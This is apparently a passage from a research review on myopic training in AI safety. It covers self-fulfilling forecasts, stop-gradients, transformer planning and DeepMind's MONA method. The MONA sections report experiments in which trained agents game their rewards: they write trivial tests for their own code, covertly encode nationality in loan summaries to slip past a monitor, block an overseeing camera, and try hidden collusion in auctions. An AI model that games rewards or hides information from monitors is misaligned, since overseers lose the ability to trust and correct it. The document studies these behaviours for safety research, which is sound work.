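Concern that myopia would make models less capable probably slowed the work too, though the evidence is indirect. LCDT was the most exact proposal, and its critics thought an agent using it could do very little. Quintin Pope raised a related problem with step 7 of Hubinger's plan. Labs had adopted self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, because it gave the best results. Pope didn't expect them to follow a leader who used a weaker method, and thought they would accept little loss of performance from myopic training. Hubinger answered that labs copy whatever works first, as they had with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and that alignment is part of what makes a product good. Neither had a measurement of how much capability would be lost.

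The arrival of large language models explains the change of subject better than the other reasons do, though this explanation is inferred from the titles and dates. In 2019 researchers were reasoning about hypothetical learned optimizers. By 2023 they had capable systems trained mainly to predict the next word, and could test whether those systems were myopic. Hubinger also moved in this direction with *Conditioning Predictive Models* in 2023.

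Hubinger also kept working on the problem behind step 2. The 2021 plan recommended starting on the test for myopia with automated auditing, the use of AI to find hidden flaws in models. In 2025 he co-wrote *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which is included in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. An auditor of this kind looks for whatever objective a model has and can start without a definition of myopia.

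## 2019 to 2025: whether predictive models are myopic, in theory and in tests

A model that optimizes only the score of its current forecast can still have an incentive to influence the outcome. Models that only make predictions look like the most natural example of myopic systems, because training scores each prediction against its own target. But when people read a forecast and act on it, the forecast can change the outcome. The model can then score well by issuing forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict, as well as by predicting accurately.

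### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski described the problem in October 2019 in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". A company has a machine that answers questions about the future, and the characters argue about what it will do if it optimizes only for accuracy. An intern points out that its answers will shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy and push prices up, and if it predicts a fall, they will sell and push prices down. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine should make.

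*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists the story's other worries. The machine might push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, such as permanent oppression. It might also push the world towards surprising events. Someone who can cause such an event can profit from a prediction market by betting on it first, and rival predictors inside a learning system may have a similar incentive. The last worry is a learned optimizer, a part of the machine that, late in the story, thinks strategically and sometimes gives inaccurate answers for its own purposes. Training keeps it because it is useful overall.

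The same page collects real examples. In the summer of 2014, a forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. It helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower, which made the forecast less accurate. A commenter gave an example of the reverse, in which option prices moved towards the Black-Scholes pricing formula after its publication because traders adopted it. Forecasts changed outcomes in these examples, but nobody changed an outcome in order to score better as a forecaster.

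Demski didn't endorse any one character's view. A mathematician in the story argues that training only moves each answer towards what happened, which is close to Demski's own argument about supervised learning. Demski thought most learning algorithms neither search for a self-fulfilling forecast nor reliably reach one. Their forecasts might also cycle, much as publicity makes some fashions popular and ends others.

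### A forecast that causes a bank run

Three years later, Treutlein and Hudson (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, worked out what a forecaster would do if it maximized its score and knew that it could influence the outcome. Suppose that it gives an event the probability p, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. One common measure, the quadratic score, is 1 − (p − y)². If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

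1 − q + 2pq − p².

As long as q doesn't depend on the forecast, this is highest at p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. Scoring rules with this property are called "strictly proper". The logarithmic score that developers use to train language models is also strictly proper.

The property no longer protects honesty if q depends on p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

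f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a "fixed point" if f(p) = p, which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. (A fixed point need not be a self-fulfilling prediction. As a commenter on the 2022 post noted, a forecast that the sun will rise is accurate, but not because somebody made it.)

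Putting f(p) in place of q in the formula for the expected score gives these values:

| Forecast | Probability of a run after the forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The forecaster gets the highest score by reporting that a run is certain, even though its own estimate gives the bank a 5.4% chance of avoiding one. It could have reported 10%, which would have been accurate and far better for the bank. Using the logarithmic score makes little difference. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so the highest-scoring report falls to about 97%, but the probability of a run is still about 94%.

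This forecaster may be perfectly myopic in the time-limited sense. It optimizes its score on a single forecast, without regard to later questions. It causes the run because doing so gives it the highest score on the present question.

### How far the best report is from the truth

A forecaster that could choose only among fixed points would favor extreme ones. Treutlein and Hudson proved that a fixed point farther from 50% always scores higher under any strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike. Other strictly proper scores favor one outcome regardless of which is more predictable, so a badly chosen score could give a forecaster an incentive to cause bank runs.

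The forecaster usually won't report a fixed point, even if there is only one. Suppose the event has a probability of 70% when the forecast is 70%, and each extra point in the forecast raises that probability by a quarter of a point. The only fixed point is 70%, with an expected score of 0.79. But a forecast of 80% raises the true probability to 72.5% and has an expected score of 0.795. The forecaster loses less from being inaccurate than it gains from making the event more predictable.

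Treutlein and Hudson compare this to a trader who owns many shares that pay out if an event occurs. The trader may be willing to buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because this raises the value of the shares the trader already owns.

Under the quadratic score, the best report satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

unless it is 0% or 100%. Here f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. In the last example the error is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a similar result for strictly proper scores in general. If nature picks the function f at random from any reasonably smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero.

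The errors can be substantial. If changing a forecast changes the event's probability by at most a quarter as much, the quadratic score allows errors of up to 12.5 percentage points and the logarithmic score allows errors of up to about 5. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated ways that a forecast could influence the outcome. The best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

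With two outcomes, a special score can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by penalizing the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error below one percentage point when the influence is a quarter, the score that Treutlein and Hudson suggested would penalize a small mistake near 75% about 270,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that these penalties vary exponentially under every score with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Better scoring therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the other option is to change what the forecaster optimizes.

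### Where learning with a stop-gradient ends

In January 2023, Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, considered a forecaster that adjusts its forecast to match the world but never adjusts the world to match its forecast. It treats the event's current probability as given, even though that probability came about partly through its own forecast. It can settle only on a forecast p* that satisfies

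p* = argmaxₚ S(p, f(p*)),

where S(p, q) is the expected score. This has the same form as the Nash equilibrium that Demski had used to explain stop-gradients. Since a strictly proper score rewards honesty when the probability is given, every such forecast is a fixed point.

In the bank example, the forecaster compares its forecast with the present probability of a run and moves the forecast towards that probability. If it moves the whole way at each step, a forecast of 50% becomes 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%. A forecast of 70% becomes 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually 90%. Learning won't settle at 60% unless it starts exactly there. Near that point the probability of a run changes faster than the forecast (f′ = 1.225), so a small deviation from 60% grows. The forecaster approaches a nearby fixed point if f′ is below 1 there and its learning steps are small enough.

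A myopic predictor of this kind can therefore still make self-fulfilling predictions, including one that ruins a bank. But it doesn't choose among them to serve a goal. Whether it ends at 10% or 90% depends on where it started, and a run at 90% is an accident of learning, whereas the score-maximizing forecaster would aim for the run. The myopic predictor's forecasts are also accurate, so developers could limit it to questions with a single, harmless fixed point. That precaution doesn't work with a score-maximizer, which may not report the fixed point.

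Causal decision theory produces the same restraint in some situations, but not in the newspaper example. If the event depends on what somebody expects the forecaster to say, as in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes the probability as given and settles on a fixed point. The newspaper's readers, however, react to the forecast itself, so a causal agent counts their reaction as an effect of its choice and forecasts a run with certainty.

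The training method also matters. Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes has the stop-gradient built in, because it only measures how a different forecast would have scored on the same outcome. Q-learning compares the scores that forecasts receive, including any effect they have on the outcome, so it would rate 100% highest in the bank example. Treutlein and Hudson add that a search over learning algorithms would favor those without a stop-gradient if it compared their total loss over an episode. Krueger and colleagues had found this effect with their outer loop. Even when training sets the right incentive, the finished model might pursue something else on new questions.

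### Using a predictor for long-term work

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, based a safety strategy on treating a language model as a predictor of the text that someone would collect from the world. Users describe observations that make a useful text likely, rather than giving the model a goal. For example, they might describe a researcher starting a project and have the model predict what that researcher will have written a year later, so that the planning in the answer is the predicted researcher's.

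The strategy assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. A model that isn't myopic might, for instance, try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, and feeding its predictions back into it strengthens that incentive. A myopic predictor would describe such a plan only if it was predicting an agent that would carry it out, so the strategy also requires users to make sure that the model is predicting people and not a dangerous AI.

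Hubinger and colleagues thought predictors were less likely than other models to become deceptive, partly for the same reason. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't directly reward anything long-term, so the model would have to acquire a long-term goal as an extra step. The goal of prediction is also simple to state for a model that already understands the world, so a deceptive model would gain little from having a simpler goal. This is a version of the comparison that Hebbar had tried to calculate. But a good predictor of people has to be able to plan as people do, and training might lead the model to use that ability for its own planning. The researchers considered this especially likely if developers then trained the model by reinforcement learning.

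They didn't expect myopia to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. A model that maximizes the accuracy of each prediction separately still has an incentive to make the outcome stable and easy to predict. Very predictable worlds are rarely good, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Readers also can't be relied on to reject a bad forecast. Shareholders who learn that a stock will fall do best to sell, even if they would all prefer it to rise.

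Training a model on old text doesn't determine whether it will take the influence of its predictions into account. Its predictions never affected that text, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it for doing so.

One remedy is to ask the model about a world in which nobody acts on its answer. People could commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and ask the model what happens in that case. This removes the forecast's direct influence on the outcome, but other AI systems in that world might work out what the model would have said and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the question should probably describe a world without any powerful AI systems.

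They would have preferred a predictor that ignores the influence of its predictions, which they call "consequence-blindness". One way to get this property would be lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). In the bank example, an LCDT forecaster ignores the effect of its forecast on the depositors' decisions and instead assumes they respond to a forecast drawn from its prior. Suppose this prior gives equal chances to forecasts of 10% and 90%. The forecaster then calculates the probability of a run as 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%, whatever it publishes, so it publishes 50%. The real probability of a run is then 47.6%. This forecaster has no incentive to cause a run, but its forecast is slightly inaccurate because the depositors respond to the published forecast, not to one drawn from the prior.

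Hubinger and colleagues saw no reliable way to train such a predictor. They thought it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns, and they weren't sure that a decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions. In 2021, Hubinger had used LCDT to argue that myopia was easy to specify, but how to train a model to be myopic was an open problem then too. Here LCDT was one of several possible remedies.

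Two problems from the earlier debate returned with predictors. Hubinger and colleagues thought it would probably take interpretability to be confident that imagined simulators couldn't influence a predictor. Forwarding the guarantee is also harder because a predictor, unlike an aligned agent, has no preference against running a dangerous algorithm that it finds in an internal search.

### Whether transformers prepare for later words

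All of this assumes that language models are myopic predictors, and by 2024 researchers could test parts of that assumption. One test concerns how a transformer processes text. The model works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes internal values, called hidden states, and uses them to predict the next token. Computations at later positions can also use these hidden states.

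During training, the loss at each position therefore changes both the computation at that position and the computations at earlier positions whose results the model used. So pre-training rewards a model for computing something now that will help it predict a later token, and in this respect it isn't myopic from one token to the next. It doesn't reward the model for making the text easier to predict, because the text is already fixed.

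Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much models use this opportunity. Earlier researchers had found that hidden states contain information about tokens further ahead. There are two possible explanations. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something for a later token that doesn't help with the present one. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever the model computes for the present token also happens to help with later ones.

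To separate the two, they trained some models with a stop-gradient between positions, so that the loss at one token could not change the computations at earlier ones. The resulting parameters θ* should satisfy

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss at position i. All earlier positions keep the parameters θ*, and only the present position's parameters vary. This is again the form of Demski's Nash equilibrium, and it gives "myopic" an exact meaning for a transformer. The difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, the "myopia gap", measures how much the task rewards pre-caching.

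They first built a task that calls for it. The model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to calculate sin(10x) for each of the previous ten numbers x and add up the results. The easy method is to calculate each sine when its number appears and store it. Calculating all ten at the moment of need is much harder for a small network. The researchers trained two-layer transformers and got these losses, divided by p to make the rows comparable:

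| Probability p that the model needs the sum | Loss after myopic training | Loss after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums. The ordinary models did well even at p = 1%, where the chance that a given sine is never needed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Wu and colleagues also found each sine inside the ordinary models at the position of its own number, before it was needed.

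On real text, the gap was small for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A model of that size loses little if the computation at each position serves only that position's prediction, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, and it was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Models of that size are now small, so the trend is a better guide to current systems than the GPT-2 result, though it would have to continue to much larger sizes.

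A model that pre-caches computes information that helps it predict later words in the same text, but it may have no preference about anything that happens after the text ends. The stop-gradient between positions wouldn't guarantee myopic cognition either, because the computation at a single position could still serve a long-term goal. The experiment measures how a model distributes its computation, not the model's goals, which deceptive alignment depends on.

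### Rhymes planned in advance

In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for planning inside a finished model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit".

The researchers then tested whether those features affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted the feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the planned word helped determine the words before it, which is stronger evidence of planning than finding information about a later word in the hidden states.

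The experiment rules out the simplest picture of a language model, in which the model chooses each word without regard to what follows. It doesn't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because the planned rhyme may already help with the next token, just as a writer who has chosen the last word of a line can make a better choice of the first. The plan also covers only one line of verse. A model that imitates poets has to plan lines as poets do, and under Hebbar's definition it would still be myopic if it used the plan only to work out what a poet would write.

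### What models say about rewards and predictors

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, then put the questions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some questions offered a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and others asked about Newcomb's problem. Larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, tended to prefer the later reward and to take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

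Advocates of myopia would not have wanted either answer. An agent that gives up a reward now for a larger one later isn't time-limited myopic, and an agent that takes one box may cooperate with its own earlier and later runs. But the answers are weak evidence about how a model reasons. People often write that patience is wise, so a perfectly myopic predictor of human text would say so too. The models also received no reward, whichever answer they gave.

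*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) later tested models' knowledge of decision theory separately from their attitudes. The knowledge questions have answers that every decision theorist accepts, such as what a particular theory recommends. The attitude questions are about what the agent should do where the theories disagree. Attitudes varied a great deal between models from different developers, but models that did better on the knowledge questions leaned more towards evidential decision theory.

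This makes it less likely that the answers favoring one-boxing come only from confusion about the problem. It also weakens the hope that more capable models will reason causally by default. That hope matters because evidential reasoning is enough to make the agents in Xu and Hubinger's button example hold back. The later experiment on Kimi showed that reinforcement learning can also shift such answers, so a model's stated decision theory depends partly on its latest training. None of these questionnaires tested whether a model would give up reward in one episode to gain it in another.

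## 2025 to 2026: myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of myopic training for AI agents, which they named "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*). Farquhar and colleagues also published it in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. All three posts from 2025 on LessWrong's myopia list are about this method. Earlier work on myopia was mainly about deceptive alignment, while MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward for undesired behavior through several interdependent steps.

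Developers can often correct a reward hack once they notice it, but Farquhar, Lindner and Shah were concerned with future systems whose plans people can't judge well enough to notice one. Their blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* states two assumptions behind the method. The first is that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long series of actions, and the second is that a reward hack within a single action is usually less dangerous than one spread over many. One action gives an agent few ways to undermine its evaluation, and designers can keep each action small. A long plan can lead to situations that nobody has experienced, where people can hardly tell what an action will do. If both assumptions hold, a method that prevents only multi-step hacks is still progress.

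### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to a proposal Paul Christiano made in December 2014, in which a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action that leads to the best outcome, even if nobody else can see why. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think strongest, even if a goal-directed agent would find a stronger one.

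Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by Hugh's ability as well as Arthur's own. Christiano thought this limit was acceptable because mistakes would do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, but it doesn't work against Hugh in pursuit of a distorted goal. Christiano also hoped that developers could start with a simple agent overseen by an ordinary person, then improve the agent and overseer together.

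Whether Arthur takes risks depends heavily on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by giving intermediate ratings. If he gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. According to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Christiano's underlying intuition was that approval-directed agents wouldn't lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors wouldn't want them to.

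One of the MONA researchers wrote in the comments on the blog post that the idea had come from Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, whose work on decoupled approval Xu and Hubinger had cited. Steve Byrnes had described the same idea as "process-based supervision" a couple of years before MONA. Rohin Shah, who had defended approval against Richard Ngo in 2020, set MONA's initial goals with Sebastian Farquhar.

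### Immediate reward plus approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent at step i towards the action that maximizes

E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …],

the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the episode. In MONA it pushes the agent towards the action that maximizes

E[rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ],

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The approval is non-myopic, because the overseer judges how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward", as opposed to "foresight-via-optimization", in which the training algorithm itself carries later rewards back to earlier actions. An agent trained with MONA can thus do long-term work, but it learns only strategies whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer. To put this into practice, developers let the agent complete a whole episode, cut the record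 into episodes of one step each, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary training algorithm on the result.

Ngo had argued that such approval can lead to the same behavior as summed reward, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that this happens in one case. If the approval is the exact value of the best possible continuation, MONA finds a policy that maximizes the environment's total reward, and if that reward contains a flaw worth exploiting, the policy exploits it. MONA's protection against such exploits depends on an overseer who gives credit only for consequences that they can foresee and would want.

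In Ngo's example, starting work is worth 2 now and 3 later, and taking over extra servers is worth 0 now and 10 later. Suppose the overseer asks how they would finish the job themselves, rather than trying to predict what the agent would do with the servers. They would use the servers for the same honest work, worth 3. Taking the servers then totals 0 + 3 = 3 and starting work totals 2 + 3 = 5, so the agent starts work.

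A second theorem covers this kind of overseer. If approval is the value of letting an expert finish the task, an agent trained perfectly with MONA gets at least as much expected reward as the expert. Perfect imitation would only match the expert, but the MONA agent can do better because at each step it may find an action the expert wouldn't have thought of but would rate highly.

### The control-incentive theorem

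The main theorem uses causal influence diagrams, the tool that Koen Holtman had related to LCDT. An agent that makes one decision D has an incentive to control a variable X exactly when the diagram contains a path

D → X → U,

where U is something that counts towards the agent's utility. In the diagram for step i, the action aᵢ leads to the situation sᵢ, which leads to sᵢ₊₁ and so on. Under ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward counts, and each one lies at the end of a path

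aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ.

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every situation and reward from step i to the end of the episode. Under MONA, only rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ count, and both depend directly on sᵢ, so the agent has an incentive to control sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but not any later situation or reward.

The proof assumes that no arrow runs from a later situation into the approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, that arrow exists and the incentive returns. The theorem is also about the training objective, not the trained model. LCDT removes arrows from the agent's own picture of the world when the agent decides, whereas MONA removes them from the calculation of the training signal and leaves that picture unchanged.

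### Tests that an agent writes for itself

In the first experiment, a language model gets a programming problem. It first writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, then writes the program. The task represents work where people have to rely on an AI's help to measure how well the AI has done.

The agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A fixed copy of the same model scored the agent's tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with 10 to 20 other tests that the agent never saw.

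The researchers trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, repeating the training with several random seeds. Both groups got the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program could influence how the agent learned to write tests. Suppose that thorough tests lead to a program that passes 70% of them and trivial tests lead to one that passes 100%, while the tests themselves get equal scores. Ordinary training would then give the trivial tests 0.3 more credit than the thorough ones, while MONA would give both the same credit.

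After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times. One agent, asked for a program that sorts a list, wrote tests that used only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returns the list unchanged. This program is also eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduces its penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agents wrote programs that always return the same value. The MONA agents sorted the list with Python's sorting function. They got less reward in training than the ordinary agents but did better on the hidden tests.

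The comparison required a model that would sometimes try hacking. In early versions of the task, Gemini hardly ever hacked, and both methods produced honest agents. Gemini was also good at such problems before training, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believed that this prompt subtly changed what the model explored. In the final version, agents in both groups tried trivial tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

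### Loan decisions

The second experiment also has two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads an invented application for a $5,000 loan and writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A separate model rates how strongly the summary alludes to nationality, from 0 to 10, and each point subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

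The researchers built the data so that an agent could earn more reward by using nationality. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant earned more than they spent and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these answers at random. Finally, they made every applicant whose final answer was "accept" Welsh and the rest English. Cash flow therefore predicts the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. An agent that ignores nationality can get an average reward of at most 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, while one that uses it can get 1.

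In training runs with five random seeds, the ordinary agents scored far above 0.4 even though the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. They had learned to hide the information in the wording of their summaries. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in an application and keeping the correct answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect their scores.

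The researchers tested whether this was really a multi-step hack or whether the agent had simply found summaries that would sway any reader. They gave the summaries to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, and let it make the decisions. Early in training the agent had only a small advantage over the frozen model, so its hack required little coordination between the two steps. The advantage grew as training went on, which means the agent was learning to use its own hints better than another model could.

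In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the visible text and passed the information on in hidden form, so the penalty wasn't what led it to hide nationality in this task. The researchers suspected that Gemini already had a strong tendency to avoid the subject, perhaps because of its safety training, and so explored indirect methods first, and that training reinforced whichever of them worked. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who monitors a model's written reasoning, since a model may learn to conceal something without being trained against a monitor. It also weakens the experiment as evidence for the familiar claim that training against a monitor causes concealment.

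The researchers also reported an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes exchanging hidden signals through their bids, but always went back to competing. MONA agents competed too, so there was no difference to measure.

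### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment uses a simulated 4-by-4 grid in which the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent looks. The intended task is to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, with a limit of 50 steps. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole. For example, pushing in one box as intended in 10 steps earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 25 steps earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

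Here the agent is a table of values rather than a neural network. Value iteration fills in the table by working backwards from the rewards, and after M rounds the table takes M steps into account. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to 50 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. To generate the approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each situation is to an agent that pushes in one box and stops, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

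Agents with accurate approval and M = 1 did what the designers intended. As M increased, more of them blocked the camera. With noisier approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise there was some value of M at which they did well and didn't hack. Agents with very noisy approval hacked more than agents with none. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the harder the hack was, the larger M could safely be. Real designers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

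The relation between M and reward has exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. For similar reasons, they couldn't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of reward hack. If the first step of a hack happens to look good by itself, a myopic agent will take it by accident. They considered this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

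They repeated the experiment with neural networks, averaging over ten runs of each method, and got the same contrast. They also started MONA from a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new one needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than merely keeping agents from discovering the hack.

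### Approval that depends on outcomes

Reward hacking returned in the loan task when the researchers based approval on evidence about what a summary led to. They gave each summary to a frozen model and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent still made its own loan decision afterwards, but that decision no longer affected the approval for the summary, so training gave the agent no incentive to coordinate with its future self. It nevertheless learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, although the frozen model had never learned to cooperate. In terms of the theorem, there was again a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the agent's reward.

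The overseer should therefore approve an action because the plan seems good, without checking what really happens. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to arrive at approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose value they can't see |
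| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as success |
| Finishes the task and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and copies the ordinary calculation | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

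The main language-model experiments used the second method, and the frozen model is an example of the fourth. The researchers expected the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have made.

The researchers' position on prediction markets shifted slightly. In the blog post, they accepted a market as a source of approval. A reader objected in the comments that traders might bet on an agent's success without anyone understanding how it would succeed, and one of the researchers agreed that individual people would then no longer understand the strategy. In the loan task, traders could notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the approval for the hack. Three months later, the team said more firmly that an overseer who rates outcomes foreseen by a highly accurate predictor brings back the incentive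 to hack.

### Whether MONA is just human feedback

Readers asked whether MONA was anything more than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies already use to train chatbots by having people rate single responses. The researchers agreed that the two are similar, since RLHF is also myopic optimization of human approval. They said their result is, in one sense, a reason to prefer this kind of training to reinforcement learning over whole tasks. MONA adds an immediate reward from the environment, such as whether a program runs, and the option of looking a limited number of steps ahead.

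Another reader asked whether MONA meant rewarding the process and never the outcome. A researcher answered that the choice between process and outcome rewards is separate from MONA. Developers can reward each step for being good and still let training carry those rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns whatever process looks good and leads to high reward. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments also received rewards at each step, and they still hacked their rewards.

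In the same discussion, one commenter expected an agent that uses a computer to learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing. The researcher thought it would be inefficient rather than useless. If an overseer wrongly approves a click on "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step, and they're unlikely to repeat the mistake right away. The researcher recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and prevents many simple errors.

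### What it costs

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs happened to remove the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that people can evaluate them reliably and no single step can do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent. Abram Demski raised a similar question in 2019 about an agent that cares only about the next second.

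The method also gives up good plans that people can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. An agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. The agents in the language-model experiments did improve on the hidden measures of success, so they learned something from the approval of a model of similar ability. But both tasks were chosen because agents can get more reward in them by reward hacking. The researchers hadn't compared MONA with ordinary training on realistic tasks where reward hacking brings no such gain.

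The MONA paper advised developers not to use the method on the systems of 2025. It argued that those systems were weak enough, and their uses low enough in stakes, that developers should instead watch more closely for reward hacking and correct it. It predicted that this would fail for more capable agents, since an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it instead of behaving well. It compared a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. It made an exception to its advice against using MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

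A commenter asked why AI companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. The researcher answered that agents were not yet doing much serious reward hacking, so in early 2025 the method would mostly have lowered their measured performance. By then the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work on MONA.

### A test with learned approval

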